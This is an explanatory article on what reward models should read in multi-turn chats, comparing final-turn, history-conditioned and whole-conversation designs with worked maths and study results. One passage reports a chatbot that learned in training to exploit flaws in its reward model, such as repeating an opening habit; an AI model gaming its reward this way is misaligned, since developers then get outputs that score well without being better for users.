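# Full dialogue history or final turn only: what reward models should read in multi-turn conversations

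## What a reward model reads and what it scores

A reward model is a language model trained to give an AI system's replies numerical scores, with higher scores for the replies people prefer. It stands in for human judges, who are too slow and too expensive to grade every reply a chatbot produces in training. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, describes reward models trained on more than a million choices that annotators made between two replies. Developers use the scores mainly for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher, and for best-of-N selection, which generates N candidate replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

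There is little doubt about what a reward model should read when there is only one question and one answer. The choice is harder in a conversation with several turns, each made up of a user message and the assistant's reply, because earlier turns may contain information that affects what a good final reply would be. A developer can give the reward model only the last turn or the whole conversation. The developer must also decide whether the score grades the last reply or the assistant's conduct over the whole conversation. These two decisions are easy to confuse because the same input can be used for either kind of score.

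### From text to one number

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) presented an open reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. The model is a convenient example because the code that turns its input into a score is public and 41 lines long.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries for Eurus-RM). Each token becomes a vector, which in Eurus-RM is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through the 32 layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current chatbots. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. By the last layer, the vector at the end of the reply can therefore contain information from any earlier part of the input, including a remark the user made several turns ago, provided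 the developer included that remark in the input.

An ordinary language model's final layer turns that last vector into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces that layer with a much smaller linear head, which multiplies the vector's 4,096 numbers by 4,096 learned weights and adds up the products to get the score. In the Eurus-RM files that hanbin uploaded in *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, the head computes a score at every token and the code returns only the last one. Other reward models pool their vectors differently. Meta replaced the final layer in the same way for its own reward models, and started them from checkpoints of the chat model, reasoning that a reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might favour hallucinations.

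*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, calls models of this kind scalar reward models, and calls their scoring pointwise when each reply is scored independently of its rival. The survey distinguishes them from generative reward models, which write a critique. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade replies in words, is generative. What to include in the input matters for LLM judges too, but the training method described next is for scalar models.

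### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs: two candidates, one of which carries the label "better". Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, write each pair as a triple (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the conversation, y_w the winning reply and y_l the losing one. The reward model r scores both replies, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons turns the two scores into a predicted probability that the winner wins:

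p = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the winner scores 2 and the loser 1. The difference is 1, the predicted probability p that the winner is preferred is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, p would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 − p. This magnitude is 0.73 for the wrongly ordered pair and 0.27 for the correctly ordered one.

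Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, since 12 − 11 is still 1. The Bradley-Terry loss determines only the differences between the scores of replies to the same x, so any amount a reward model adds for the context alone, such as a bonus for courteous users, cancels in the subtraction. Earlier turns in a conversation can therefore change a comparison only if they make one of the two replies better or worse relative to the other.

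Some developers modify the loss. Meta subtracts a margin from the score difference and makes it larger where annotators marked their choice as significantly better, so clear cases need a wider gap. Yuan and colleagues add two terms for their reasoning data, −log σ(r(x, y_w)) and −log σ(−r(x, y_l)), which push the winner's score up and the loser's down in absolute terms. With those terms, the shift by 10 would change the loss. They argue that many different replies can be acceptable in ordinary chat, while a reasoning task has few correct answers, so the absolute score carries information. Neither modification changes what x contains, and the same loss can train a reward model whether x holds one message or fifty.

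### Three designs

Let u_t be the user's message in turn t and y_t the assistant's reply, and let T be the last turn. The history h is everything before the last user message, from u_1 and y_1 through y_(T−1). The context is the history plus u_T. There are three things a developer might build.

- A final-pair model computes r(u_T, y_T). It reads the last user message and the reply, and scores the reply.
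- A history-conditioned model computes r(h, u_T, y_T). It reads the full context and the reply, and still scores only the reply.
- A whole-conversation model computes r(C), where C is the entire conversation, final reply included. It scores all the assistant's turns together.

The final-pair model and the history-conditioned model both score the final reply, but only the history-conditioned model reads the history h. The whole-conversation model reads the same tokens as the history-conditioned model, since C is identical to (h, u_T, y_T), but it scores the whole conversation. Only the labels distinguish these two models, because annotators answered either "which of these replies is the better one here?" or "which of these conversations went better?". In a conversation of one turn, h is empty and all three designs coincide.

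Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy in turn 1, talks about something else in turns 2 and 3, and asks for a snack idea in turn 4. Candidate reply A is polished and friendly and suggests peanut butter on apple slices. Candidate reply B is one plain line that suggests yoghurt and fruit.

The final-pair model's input is only the snack request and a reply, so it doesn't include the allergy unless reply B happens to mention it. The model therefore has to give A and B the same scores for this user as for any other user who types the same request, and more training data will not change that. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who send this request can eat peanuts and 80% of those prefer A, while the other five always prefer B. Overall, A wins 76% of the time. The final-pair model with the lowest possible Bradley-Terry loss then scores A about 1.15 points above B, which predicts the group's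 preferences well but favors a dangerous reply for the five who can't eat peanuts.

A history-conditioned model has the allergy in its input, so it can score A above B for the 95 and below B for the five. Whether it does depends on its training, and training pairs that differ only in their final turn do less to teach this than one might expect.

A whole-conversation model takes the same text as input but returns one score for all four replies. If both candidate conversations share turns 1 to 3, any difference between their scores must come from the fourth reply, so in this comparison the model may behave just like a history-conditioned one. The two designs should score differently when an earlier reply is bad. If the assistant was rude in turn 2, a history-conditioned model should still give reply B a high score, because B is a good reply at that point, but a whole-conversation model should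 give the conversation a lower score, whatever happens in turn 4.

### What developers document

Sparrow, an early example from DeepMind, is a dialogue agent that combined two of the designs. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, showed raters an unfinished dialogue with several possible continuations and asked for the best one. From those choices they trained a Preference RM that scores single responses. In reinforcement learning, the reward followed the history-conditioned design, with the form R(s|c), where s is one statement by the agent and c is the dialogue that precedes it. The team also added a random distractor to each comparison, a response from elsewhere in the preference data, to help the Preference RM penalise off-topic answers. A distractor may read well by itself and can often be recognised only from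 the context, so the added comparisons train the Preference RM to use c.

Sparrow's other reward model, the Rule RM, estimates the probability that the agent broke a given rule "at any point in the dialogue". The rules include bans on threatening statements and financial advice. Because the score covers the whole conversation, it can be unhelpful for choosing a final reply, which Glaese and colleagues used it to do with eight candidates at a time. If the agent had already broken a rule in turn 1, an accurate Rule RM would give every candidate in turn 4 a high probability of violation, including the harmless ones, so its score for that rule could no longer separate good candidates from bad.

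The history-conditioned reward models in *Llama 2* take a response and its prompt, "including contexts from previous turns", and return a scalar for the quality of the response. The two responses in a pair share the same previous dialogue. Meta's own comparisons average 3.9 turns and 798.5 tokens, of which the columns for prompt and response account for only 31.4 and 234.1. The other 533 tokens are presumably earlier dialogue, since prompt and response add up to the whole example in the single-turn datasets that the paper also lists (336.0 and 35.1 make 371.1 for OpenAI's summarisation data). If so, a final-pair model would have discarded about two thirds of the average example.

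The Skywork-Reward-V2 series, a more recent set of open models, has the same form. Liu and colleagues trained eight models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million curated pairs, and in their triple the conversation takes the place of x. Both replies in a pair answer the same conversation, and each gets a separate score. The notation specifies only the format, so most conversations in the training set could still be a single question.

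Eurus-RM is difficult to classify. Its training data included 220,000 pairs of multi-turn trajectories, in which a model attempts a maths, coding or logic problem, gets feedback from a Python interpreter and a second model that acts as critic, and tries again, for at most five turns. Yuan and colleagues added 240,000 single-turn pairs from the same collection and about 343,000 pairs from two other datasets. In *Multi-turn input template*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether the score covers the last assistant message or all of them. The developers answered that in training they had set the "attn masks" of the context to 0 and those of the last assistant message to 1, and that the model had therefore learned to score the last message given one or more turns of context.

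Taken literally, the two halves of that answer contradict each other. An attention mask holds a 1 or a 0 for each token, and the transformer ignores tokens with a 0. A reward model trained with the whole context at 0 would read neither the history nor the last user message, which even a final-pair model reads. It would compute r(y_T) and could not tell whether a reply answers the question. A loss mask also holds a 1 or a 0 for each token, but it determines only which tokens count towards the training loss, and the model still reads the rest. Meta used one to set the loss on the user's tokens to zero when it fine-tuned its chat model. If the Eurus developers meant something like a loss mask, their answer makes sense.

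The released code does not help the developers' case. It uses a single mask both to tell the transformer which tokens to ignore and to find the last token marked 1, whose score it returns. Zeros over the context don't affect the search for that token, because the final 1 is still at the end of the reply, but they would remove the context from what the transformer reads. If the developers trained through this function with the mask they describe, the model read only the reply. The loss-mask reading does not fit well either, because a loss that uses one score per reply has no other tokens to leave out.

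In ordinary use, the model can read the context. The usage example on the model card, OpenBMB's *Eurus-RM-7B*, passes the question and the reply to the model as one string and masks nothing. The thread shows that the developers intended to score the last reply given its context, not the whole conversation, but it doesn't show that the model could read the context during training. Most likely, "attn masks" was used loosely for a mask that only selected what to score, but confirming this would require the training code. In the meantime, anyone who wants to use Eurus-RM on conversations can test it by replacing the allergy in turn 1 with a harmless remark, scoring replies A and B again, and checking whether the gap between them moves in the right direction.

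## When earlier turns change which reply is better

The usual case for letting a reward model read the history is that more information can't hurt. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises, and some are safer than others:

1. An ideal predictor of preferences never loses accuracy by receiving more information.
2. It gains accuracy only on pairs where the history changes which reply people prefer.
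3. Such pairs are common enough to matter.
4. A trained reward model is close enough to the ideal predictor to collect the gain.

The two claims about the ideal predictor are mathematical. Take a final message and two replies, A and B, and let p be the probability that people prefer A given the whole context. An ideal predictor that reads the context picks A when p is above one half and B otherwise, so it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Without the history it knows only p̄, the average of p over all the histories that could have come before this message and these two replies, and it is right with probability max(p̄, 1 − p̄). The average of a maximum is never smaller than the maximum of the averages:

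E[max(p, 1 − p)] ≥ max(p̄, 1 − p̄)

Suppose two histories are equally common, and the probability p that reply A is preferred to reply B is 0.9 after one and 0.3 after the other. The average is 0.6, so a predictor without the history always picks A and is right 60% of the time. A predictor with the history picks B in the 0.3 case and is right 80% of the time. If p were 0.6 instead of 0.3 after the second history, A would be the better guess after either one, and both predictors would be right 75% of the time. The history would still lower the expected Bradley-Terry loss from 0.56 to 0.50, but it wouldn't improve pairwise accuracy because it would never change the pick.

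The other two premises depend on what people say in conversations and on how models behave.

### What the last message leaves out

Earlier turns most obviously matter when the final turn refers to them. To judge replies to "Make it shorter", a reward model needs the original text, which is only in the history. If the original had 300 words, replies of 50 and 90 words both comply, and the better one is whichever kept the important points. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real conversation in which a user asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working." Only the assistant's previous reply shows which reference the user meant.

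Standing constraints are harder to spot, because the final message may contain no sign that they exist. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for constraints in long conversations, counts a reply as successful only if it satisfies every constraint still active at that turn. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks for a light travel laptop, then sets a $900 limit and asks for good Linux support, and finally writes "Not that one. Which is better?" A final-pair model, which sees only that last message and the reply, could give its highest score to a polished recommendation of a $2,000 laptop.

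That last message is also a correction. Corrections and other feedback on earlier replies are common. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports user feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and in 454 of 1,000 from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A correction can also cancel an earlier constraint. If the user raises the budget to $1,500 in turn 3, a reward model that reads the full history can still make a mistake by enforcing the old $900 limit.

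A reply can also be worse because of what the assistant has already said. For example, opening with "Okay" is harmless once but tiresome ten times in a row. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a chatbot that picked up this habit in training, and suggests that a reward model may be able to penalise the repetition once it appears in the history. Yet the chatbot still learned to exploit flaws in the reward model when trained on whole conversations, using some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, so including the repetition in the input evidently wasn't enough.

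A reply that contradicts the assistant's earlier advice is usually a bad sign, but it is an improvement if the earlier advice was false. Huang and colleagues had a language model check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found 27 that carried over a false fact from an earlier reply. A reward model that had learned to favour consistency would have rewarded those 27.

### Evidence of what this user likes

Earlier turns may also reveal a user's taste. Someone who has twice chosen the blunter of two answers will probably do so again, even if the new question doesn't mention tone. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a generative reward model that uses such choices. Its input includes the current question, the candidate replies and a random sample of the user's past choices, each recorded as a question with the chosen and rejected replies. The model uses these to write a short persona and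 then a list of weighted criteria for the current question, and scores each candidate against those criteria. It writes a new persona for each situation because the same user may want brevity while driving and something more expressive in a casual chat.

P-GenRM was first trained to imitate assessments written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for scoring the chosen reply above the rejected one and for writing assessments that covered the user's explicit preferences. During the last stage, the share of hard pairs in the training data grew.

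Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, two collections of human preferences. Other researchers had filtered the data for users whose choices looked personal. All the models below use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| LLM judge with the user's past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
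| Bradley-Terry model of the whole population | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 16 assessments and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM beats the Bradley-Terry model by about 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena, where the standard errors are about 2 points, and by 2 points on PRISM. Not all of this margin comes from information about the user, because P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before it scores. Removing the user's own choices is a better test. When P-GenRM used only the choices of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, so the user's own choices seem to matter. But those choices didn't help much without the later training. After the imitation stage alone, P-GenRM scored 66.8% and 57.1%, below the Bradley-Terry model, which had no information about individual users.

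These figures don't carry over directly to ordinary conversations. P-GenRM's input shows which reply the user rejected, but a chat transcript normally contains only one reply per turn. A history-conditioned model would have to infer the user's preferences from weaker evidence, such as a complaint about length or a thank-you.

### Self-contained questions

If the last message is "What is the boiling point of ethanol?", the earlier turns usually don't affect which of two answers is better. A reward model that reads the full history should then rank the answers the same way as one that reads only the final message and reply, and processing the history uses extra compute without improving the ranking.

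Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify turns from real conversations and found that 36.4% of user turns were self-contained. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that new requests make up 40.4% of user messages in WildChat, or 55% when opening messages are excluded. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports much lower figures for its own conversations, where completely new requests make up 12.5% of messages, or 17% when opening messages are excluded, and 57.0% of all messages extend the previous task. Part of the spread comes from differences in the categories. For example, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* counts a second translation request on the same theme as new, while *ThoughtTrace* might well count it as a variation.

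An earlier instruction can also apply to a message that makes sense on its own. If the user asked in turn 1 for all temperatures in Fahrenheit, that request would apply to the ethanol question even though the question doesn't mention it. Tannenbaum, who works at a company called Aiso, used keyword rules to search user messages for nine kinds of requirement, including budget, location and time. At least one kind appeared in an earlier message but not in the final one in 50.3% of 670 commercial conversations and 44.8% of 7,463 conversations from PRISM. Among the commercial conversations, the share rose from 36.5% of those with two user messages to 72.2% of those with five or more. Keyword rules are crude, and Tannenbaum didn't test whether the requirements missing from the final message would have changed any answer.

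### The size of the gain

These percentages count messages, but a reward model compares pairs of replies, so a developer needs to know how often the history changes which reply is better. A final message can depend heavily on the history even when both replies respect it equally well. For example, if two replies each recommend an $850 laptop with good Linux support, the reward model needs only the last message and the replies to compare them.

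So let q be the share of preference pairs in which the history matters for the comparison. Let a₀ be a reward model's accuracy on those pairs without the history and a₁ its accuracy with it, and let a be its accuracy on all other pairs, which for now stays the same either way. Overall accuracy is then:

- without history: (1 − q)a + q·a₀
- with history: (1 − q)a + q·a₁

Subtracting one from the other leaves:

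gain = q(a₁ − a₀)

Suppose that half of all final messages leave something out, and that in 30% of those cases only one of the two candidates respects what was left out, so q is 15%. The 30% is only a guess, but the example shows how a common kind of dependence can affect only a modest share of pairs. Suppose also that accuracy is 75% on the other pairs and that the final-pair model is at chance on the history-dependent ones, so a₀ is 50%. Its overall accuracy is then 0.85 × 75% + 0.15 × 50% = 71.25%.

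A history-conditioned model that is as accurate on history-dependent pairs as on the rest (a₁ = 75%) scores 75% overall, a gain of 3.75 points. If its accuracy on history-dependent pairs rises only halfway to that level (a₁ = 62.5%), it scores 73.1% overall, a gain of less than 2 points. A benchmark with a few hundred pairs could easily miss a difference that small, even though the history-conditioned model gets an additional one in eight of the history-dependent pairs right.

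Setting a₀ to 50% assumes that the final message and the replies give no hint about which reply is better. But a reply that begins "Since you're avoiding peanuts" reveals part of the history, which raises a₀ above 50% and makes the gain smaller. Hints can also mislead the final-pair model, which will do worse than guessing if the history-dependent pairs are those in which this user wants the opposite of what most people want. In the peanut example, q is 5%, a₀ is 0% and a₁ can reach 100%, for a gain of 5 points.

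### Contexts that reverse a preference

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy with and without context on examples where the better reply depends on the context. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. The two examples in a pair have the same prompt and the same two replies, but their contexts differ so that the better reply in one is the worse reply in the other. For instance, one prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply is better when the context specifies nutritional facts and history, and the other is better when it specifies the economic impact on the food industry. People who checked 100 examples for each type of context agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time.

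Every preference in the data also appears in reverse, so a model can only guess without the context, and all the models that Pitis and colleagues tested scored between 49% and 53% without it. Adding a one-sentence criterion as context raised the score of an off-the-shelf reward model built on Mistral 7B from 51.0% to 86.7%. The same model reached only 74.9% when the context described the user's situation and the model had to infer what mattered. Fine-tuning on examples of this kind raised the two scores to 98.5% and 96.2%, respectively. On Preference Bench, an existing dataset in which the context rarely decides which reply is better, adding it raised the off-the-shelf model's score only from 89.4% to 91.5%.

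In the formula, q is 100% for the reversal data, so the off-the-shelf model's gain from a stated criterion is the full 35.7 points. With the same a₀ and a₁, a q of 15% would give a gain of 5.4 points. Even that probably overstates the gain in dialogue. Most of these contexts are criteria or scenarios written to settle the comparison, and the prompts are single-turn and synthetic, as Pitis and colleagues point out. In a real conversation, the deciding fact may appear once, in passing, among several thousand words about something else. The drop from criteria to scenarios suggests that a₁ falls as the context becomes less direct.

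In a further experiment, Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the test pairs as each user would. Without a profile, the fine-tuned model scored well below chance for the third and fourth users, agreeing with them on only 31.3% and 37.0% of pairs, because its default assumptions conflicted with their tastes. With the profile in its input, it agreed on 81.5% and 80.1%. If a₀ in the worked case were 31.3% instead of 50%, the final-pair model would score 68.4% overall, and a history-conditioned model that reached 75% would gain 6.6 points rather than 3.75. Across all five users, accuracy without a profile averaged 52.8%, which is close to chance and can hide the much lower scores for individual users.

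Pitis and colleagues also found that reward models can read a context and barely respond to it. They told the models that the task was to collect bad examples, so poor replies should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would have disagreed with most of the original human preferences. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, agreed with 77.1% of the Chatbot Arena preferences without the instruction and 71.9% with it. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement dropped from 72.0% to 39.3%. The instruction is artificial, but it is short and explicit, and a model that barely responds to it is unlikely to use a remark about Linux from four turns earlier.

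### What annotators had in front of them

"Accuracy" in all these calculations means agreement with labels. If annotators never saw the earlier turns, their labels can reflect those turns only through what the last message and the replies reveal. Even an ideal predictor then gains nothing by reading the history. So it matters how much people's judgments change when they see more of a conversation.

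Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested this on 40 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another. Crowdworkers judged a recommender's reply after reading zero, three or seven earlier utterances, with three workers for each reply and question. With more context, workers agreed more on whether the reply was relevant to the request. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.53 to 0.61 to 0.70. Labels given without earlier utterances matched those given with seven only about 61% of the time, and workers without context called more replies relevant, apparently because they had no grounds for objecting.

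The pattern was different for usefulness, which workers rated on a three-point scale and with the user's next message also visible. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with three earlier utterances, then fell to 0.56 with seven. Siro and colleagues attribute the fall to conflicting evidence, as when the recommender again recommends a film the user has already seen and the user then says they'll watch it.

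In a second round, the only earlier dialogue the workers saw was the user's first statement of what they wanted, which a simple phrase search had picked out. Kappa was 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with seven utterances. That one message seems to have given the workers most of the context they needed. But users in this dataset rarely change their minds, and a first request would mislead workers if the user had later corrected it.

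This is indirect evidence for reward models, because workers graded one reply at a time. If they were generally more lenient without context, that effect would cancel out in a comparison between two replies. High agreement also doesn't make a label correct, and Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users to check against. But relevance labels changed in about four cases out of ten, which makes it hard to believe that the last exchange is enough to judge a reply.

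### When the history gets in the way

An ideal predictor would be unaffected by irrelevant turns, but language models often are affected, at least when they write replies. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) took single prompts from an existing benchmark and put up to seven related exchanges before each one. Every user message could stand alone, so the final prompt didn't depend on the earlier turns. Each chatbot answered the final prompt twice, once with the earlier conversation and once without it, and GPT-4.1 picked the better answer.

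For nine of the ten chatbots, the answer inside the conversation won less than half of its comparisons with the answer to the equivalent single prompt. The win rate was 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%. Some of the gap may come from the judge, GPT-4.1. Graf and colleagues used a template made for single-turn comparisons, which has no separate place for earlier turns. If GPT-4.1 was given only the final prompt, it was judging in the same way as a final-pair model, and it may have marked down replies that sensibly avoided repeating what the assistant had already explained.

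Huang and colleagues looked for the causes of such problems. In one example, a user received code for a data-visualisation method called UMAP, then asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The chatbot copied a setting from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed. A language model flagged 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. The researchers regenerated the flagged replies in the three most common categories after replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 problems disappeared. Some might have disappeared on any second attempt, but the result suggests that the content of the earlier replies does more harm than their length. Deleting the whole history, however, made replies clearly worse for all four chatbots tested.

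Writing a reply and scoring one are different tasks, and neither experiment tested a reward model. But reward models start from the same kind of language model, so it would be unwise to assume that accuracy on the other pairs stays at a when the history goes in. If it falls by d, the formula becomes:

gain = q(a₁ − a₀) − (1 − q)d

The second term has the larger weight whenever fewer than half of the pairs depend on history. If q is 15% and a₁ is 62.5%, a drop of 2.2 points on the other 85% of pairs cancels the gain.

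## Measured accuracy with and without the earlier turns

The gain formula requires a reward model's accuracy both with and without the history. Published measurements of both are scarce. The most direct evidence comes from *Lost in the Context* (2025), by Dou, Chen and colleagues. They trained a reward model on full conversations, then removed increasing amounts of the context at test time.

### Removing context from a trained reward model

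The reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 161,000 training pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers made these pairs. A worker chatted with a language model, saw two candidate replies at every step, picked one and continued the conversation from there. Workers picked the more helpful reply on the helpfulness task, while on the red-teaming task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Each label therefore comes from someone who had taken part in the whole conversation up to that point, so the earlier turns could have influenced it.

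Dou and colleagues removed a share of the tokens from the start of the context and gave the reward model the rest with each reply. The context includes the last user message.

| Share of context removed | Pairwise accuracy | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% | 22.0 |
| 50% | 71.88% | 21.9 |
| 90% | 68.48% | 18.5 |
| 97% | 61.84% | 11.8 |

Removing the first half of the context lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise in a test set of at most 8,500 pairs. Removing the next 40% lowered it by another 3.4 points. Removing the 7% after that lowered it by a further 6.6 points, nearly twice the previous drop for about a sixth as much text.

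This steep last step suggests that the final user message carries most of the signal the model can use. This is only an inference, because Dou and colleagues removed tokens rather than whole turns, and their curve doesn't show where the final message begins. Suppose a context has 200 tokens and the last 20 are the user's final message. Removing 90% deletes the entire history and leaves the message intact, which is the input of a final-pair model. Removing 97% leaves six tokens, perhaps "that I can make tonight?", so the reward model's input no longer includes what the user wants to make. Real contexts vary, so a 90% cut will remove part of the final message in some conversations and leave a turn or two of history in others.

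But the final message can't be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues say that a conversation typically yields about four comparisons, so roughly a quarter of the pairs should come from the first exchange and have no history. For those pairs, a 50% cut deletes half of the only question. If all the other pairs were unaffected, the 0.12-point drop would mean that accuracy on first-exchange pairs fell by only about half a point, so the model apparently does almost as well with half a question as with a whole one. Even with 97% of the context gone, it kept more than half of its margin over guessing. Much of its accuracy must come from the replies themselves, as Dou and colleagues also conclude. They call this a shortcut, support the claim with measurements of the model's attention, and propose a training method, AttnRM, to correct it.

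The table does not prove that history rarely matters. Under the gain formula, a difference of 3.5 points could come from history that matters in 7% of pairs and raises accuracy on them by 50 points. It could also come from history that matters in 35% of pairs but raises accuracy on them by only 10 points because the model uses it badly. A developer would have a lot to gain from better training only in the second case.

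Noisy labels also make the differences look smaller than they are. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured difference in accuracy is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. With one label in five wrong, a true difference of 5 points would show up as 3. Nobody knows e for HH-RLHF, but Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and described this agreement as poor.

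### Removing history is different from training without it

A more basic problem with using these figures in the gain formula is that the 68.48% comes from a model trained with full contexts and tested with most of that context removed. The formula's a₀ is the accuracy of a final-pair model, which is trained without the history.

This can make the history look more valuable than it is, because a context that starts in the middle of a sentence is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A final-pair model is trained on thousands of messages like "Make it shorter" without the original text. It learns which kind of reply most people prefer after such a message, and it learns to use hints about the history in the replies. A history-conditioned model benefits less from learning this, since the history usually supplies the missing information. A final-pair model trained on HH-RLHF might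 therefore do better than 68.48%, and the true gain from the earlier turns would then be smaller than 3.5 points.

A deletion test can also underestimate the value of the history. If a reward model has the peanut allergy in its input but never learned to use it, deleting the allergy won't change its scores, so the test will put the value of the history at zero. A better trained model could have gained 5 points from the history in that example.

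A deletion test measures how much one particular reward model relies on its context. What a developer wants to know is how much better a model could do by having the context, compared with the best alternative that doesn't. Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be:

| | Tested without history | Tested with history |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without history | 71% | 70% |
| Trained with history | 68.5% | 72% |

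A deletion test uses only the bottom row and gives a difference of 3.5 points. The developer is choosing between the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ by 1 point. Dou and colleagues measured the bottom row, which suits their purpose of showing that reward models neglect context.

### What a fair experiment would look like

Filling in the whole table requires training a final-pair model and a history-conditioned model from the same base model, on the same pairs with the same labels. Each model should be trained several times with different random seeds, because the effect may be small and results vary a little between runs of the same design.

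In Meta's own preference comparisons for Llama 2, earlier dialogue seems to make up about two thirds of the average example, so a history-conditioned model would process about three times as many tokens per pair as a final-pair model. Training both on the same pairs therefore uses far more compute for the history-conditioned model. If both use the same compute instead, the final-pair model can train on about three times as many pairs, and it might win for that reason alone. Equal pairs is the right comparison for a developer short of labels, and equal compute is right for one short of hardware.

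The results also need to be split by whether each pair depends on the history, because an overall difference of zero could mean that the history had no effect or that gains on some pairs cancelled out losses on others. One way to split them is to have two groups of annotators judge every test pair, one with the history and one without, and count a pair as history-dependent if the majority choice changes. The share of such pairs estimates q. The two models' accuracies on these pairs give a₀ and a₁, and their accuracies on the rest show whether including the history lowers accuracy when it isn't needed.

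Another control would replace each history with one of similar length from a different user's conversation. A reward model that is just as accurate with the replacement isn't using the content of the real history.

These comparisons require a large benchmark. Suppose the two models rank 15% of pairs differently and the true accuracy gain is 2 percentage points. A test then needs about 3,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Splitting the results into subgroups requires more pairs.

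A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that runs this experiment on reward models. The closest experiment retrained chat models instead. Graf and colleagues, whose benchmark compares answers inside a conversation with answers to single prompts, trained these models on synthetic conversations cut to at most one, two, four or eight user turns. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, for one series and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, for another.

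With supervised fine-tuning, adding conversations cut to one turn raised one of the benchmark's two multi-turn scores from 10.0 to 16.9, while adding longer ones raised it to between 20.7 and 21.3. Data with no history therefore produced more than 60% of the improvement seen with longer conversations. With DPO, the same score started at 37.4 and ended between 38.1 and 39.3, and the number of turns made no clear difference. The other score improved more with longer conversations under DPO, rising from 35.0 to 38.9 with one turn and to between 40.9 and 42.9 with more. Going beyond two turns did not consistently improve either score.

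These were chat models, but Graf and colleagues' reason for including the one-turn condition also applies to reward models. If a developer adds multi-turn pairs to a reward model's training data and accuracy goes up, some of the improvement may come from having more pairs. The developer can check this by training on the same pairs with the history cut off.

*History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (2025) is less relevant. It describes a chat model trained with a reward that depends on how much the model attends to important tokens in the dialogue so far. When the reward counted only tokens in the immediate input, an automatic measure of coherence fell by 1%. The reward doesn't come from human preferences, and such a small change in an automatic metric is very weak evidence about pairwise accuracy.

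### An older study that did retrain

Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues trained a separate network for each amount of dialogue history in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* (2018). This makes their study look closer to the fair experiment than it is.

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues used about 18,000 human dialogues from Persona-Chat, a collection of small talk between pairs of strangers, and a small recurrent network with 668,000 parameters. The network read 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 or 50 sentences and predicted a reward for the dialogue. They trained each version ten times and measured the correlation between predicted and true rewards on test dialogues. The correlation was weak with 1 or 3 sentences, moderate with 5 and strong with 10 or more. The best results came from 25 sentences, and increasing the number to 50 did not improve them.

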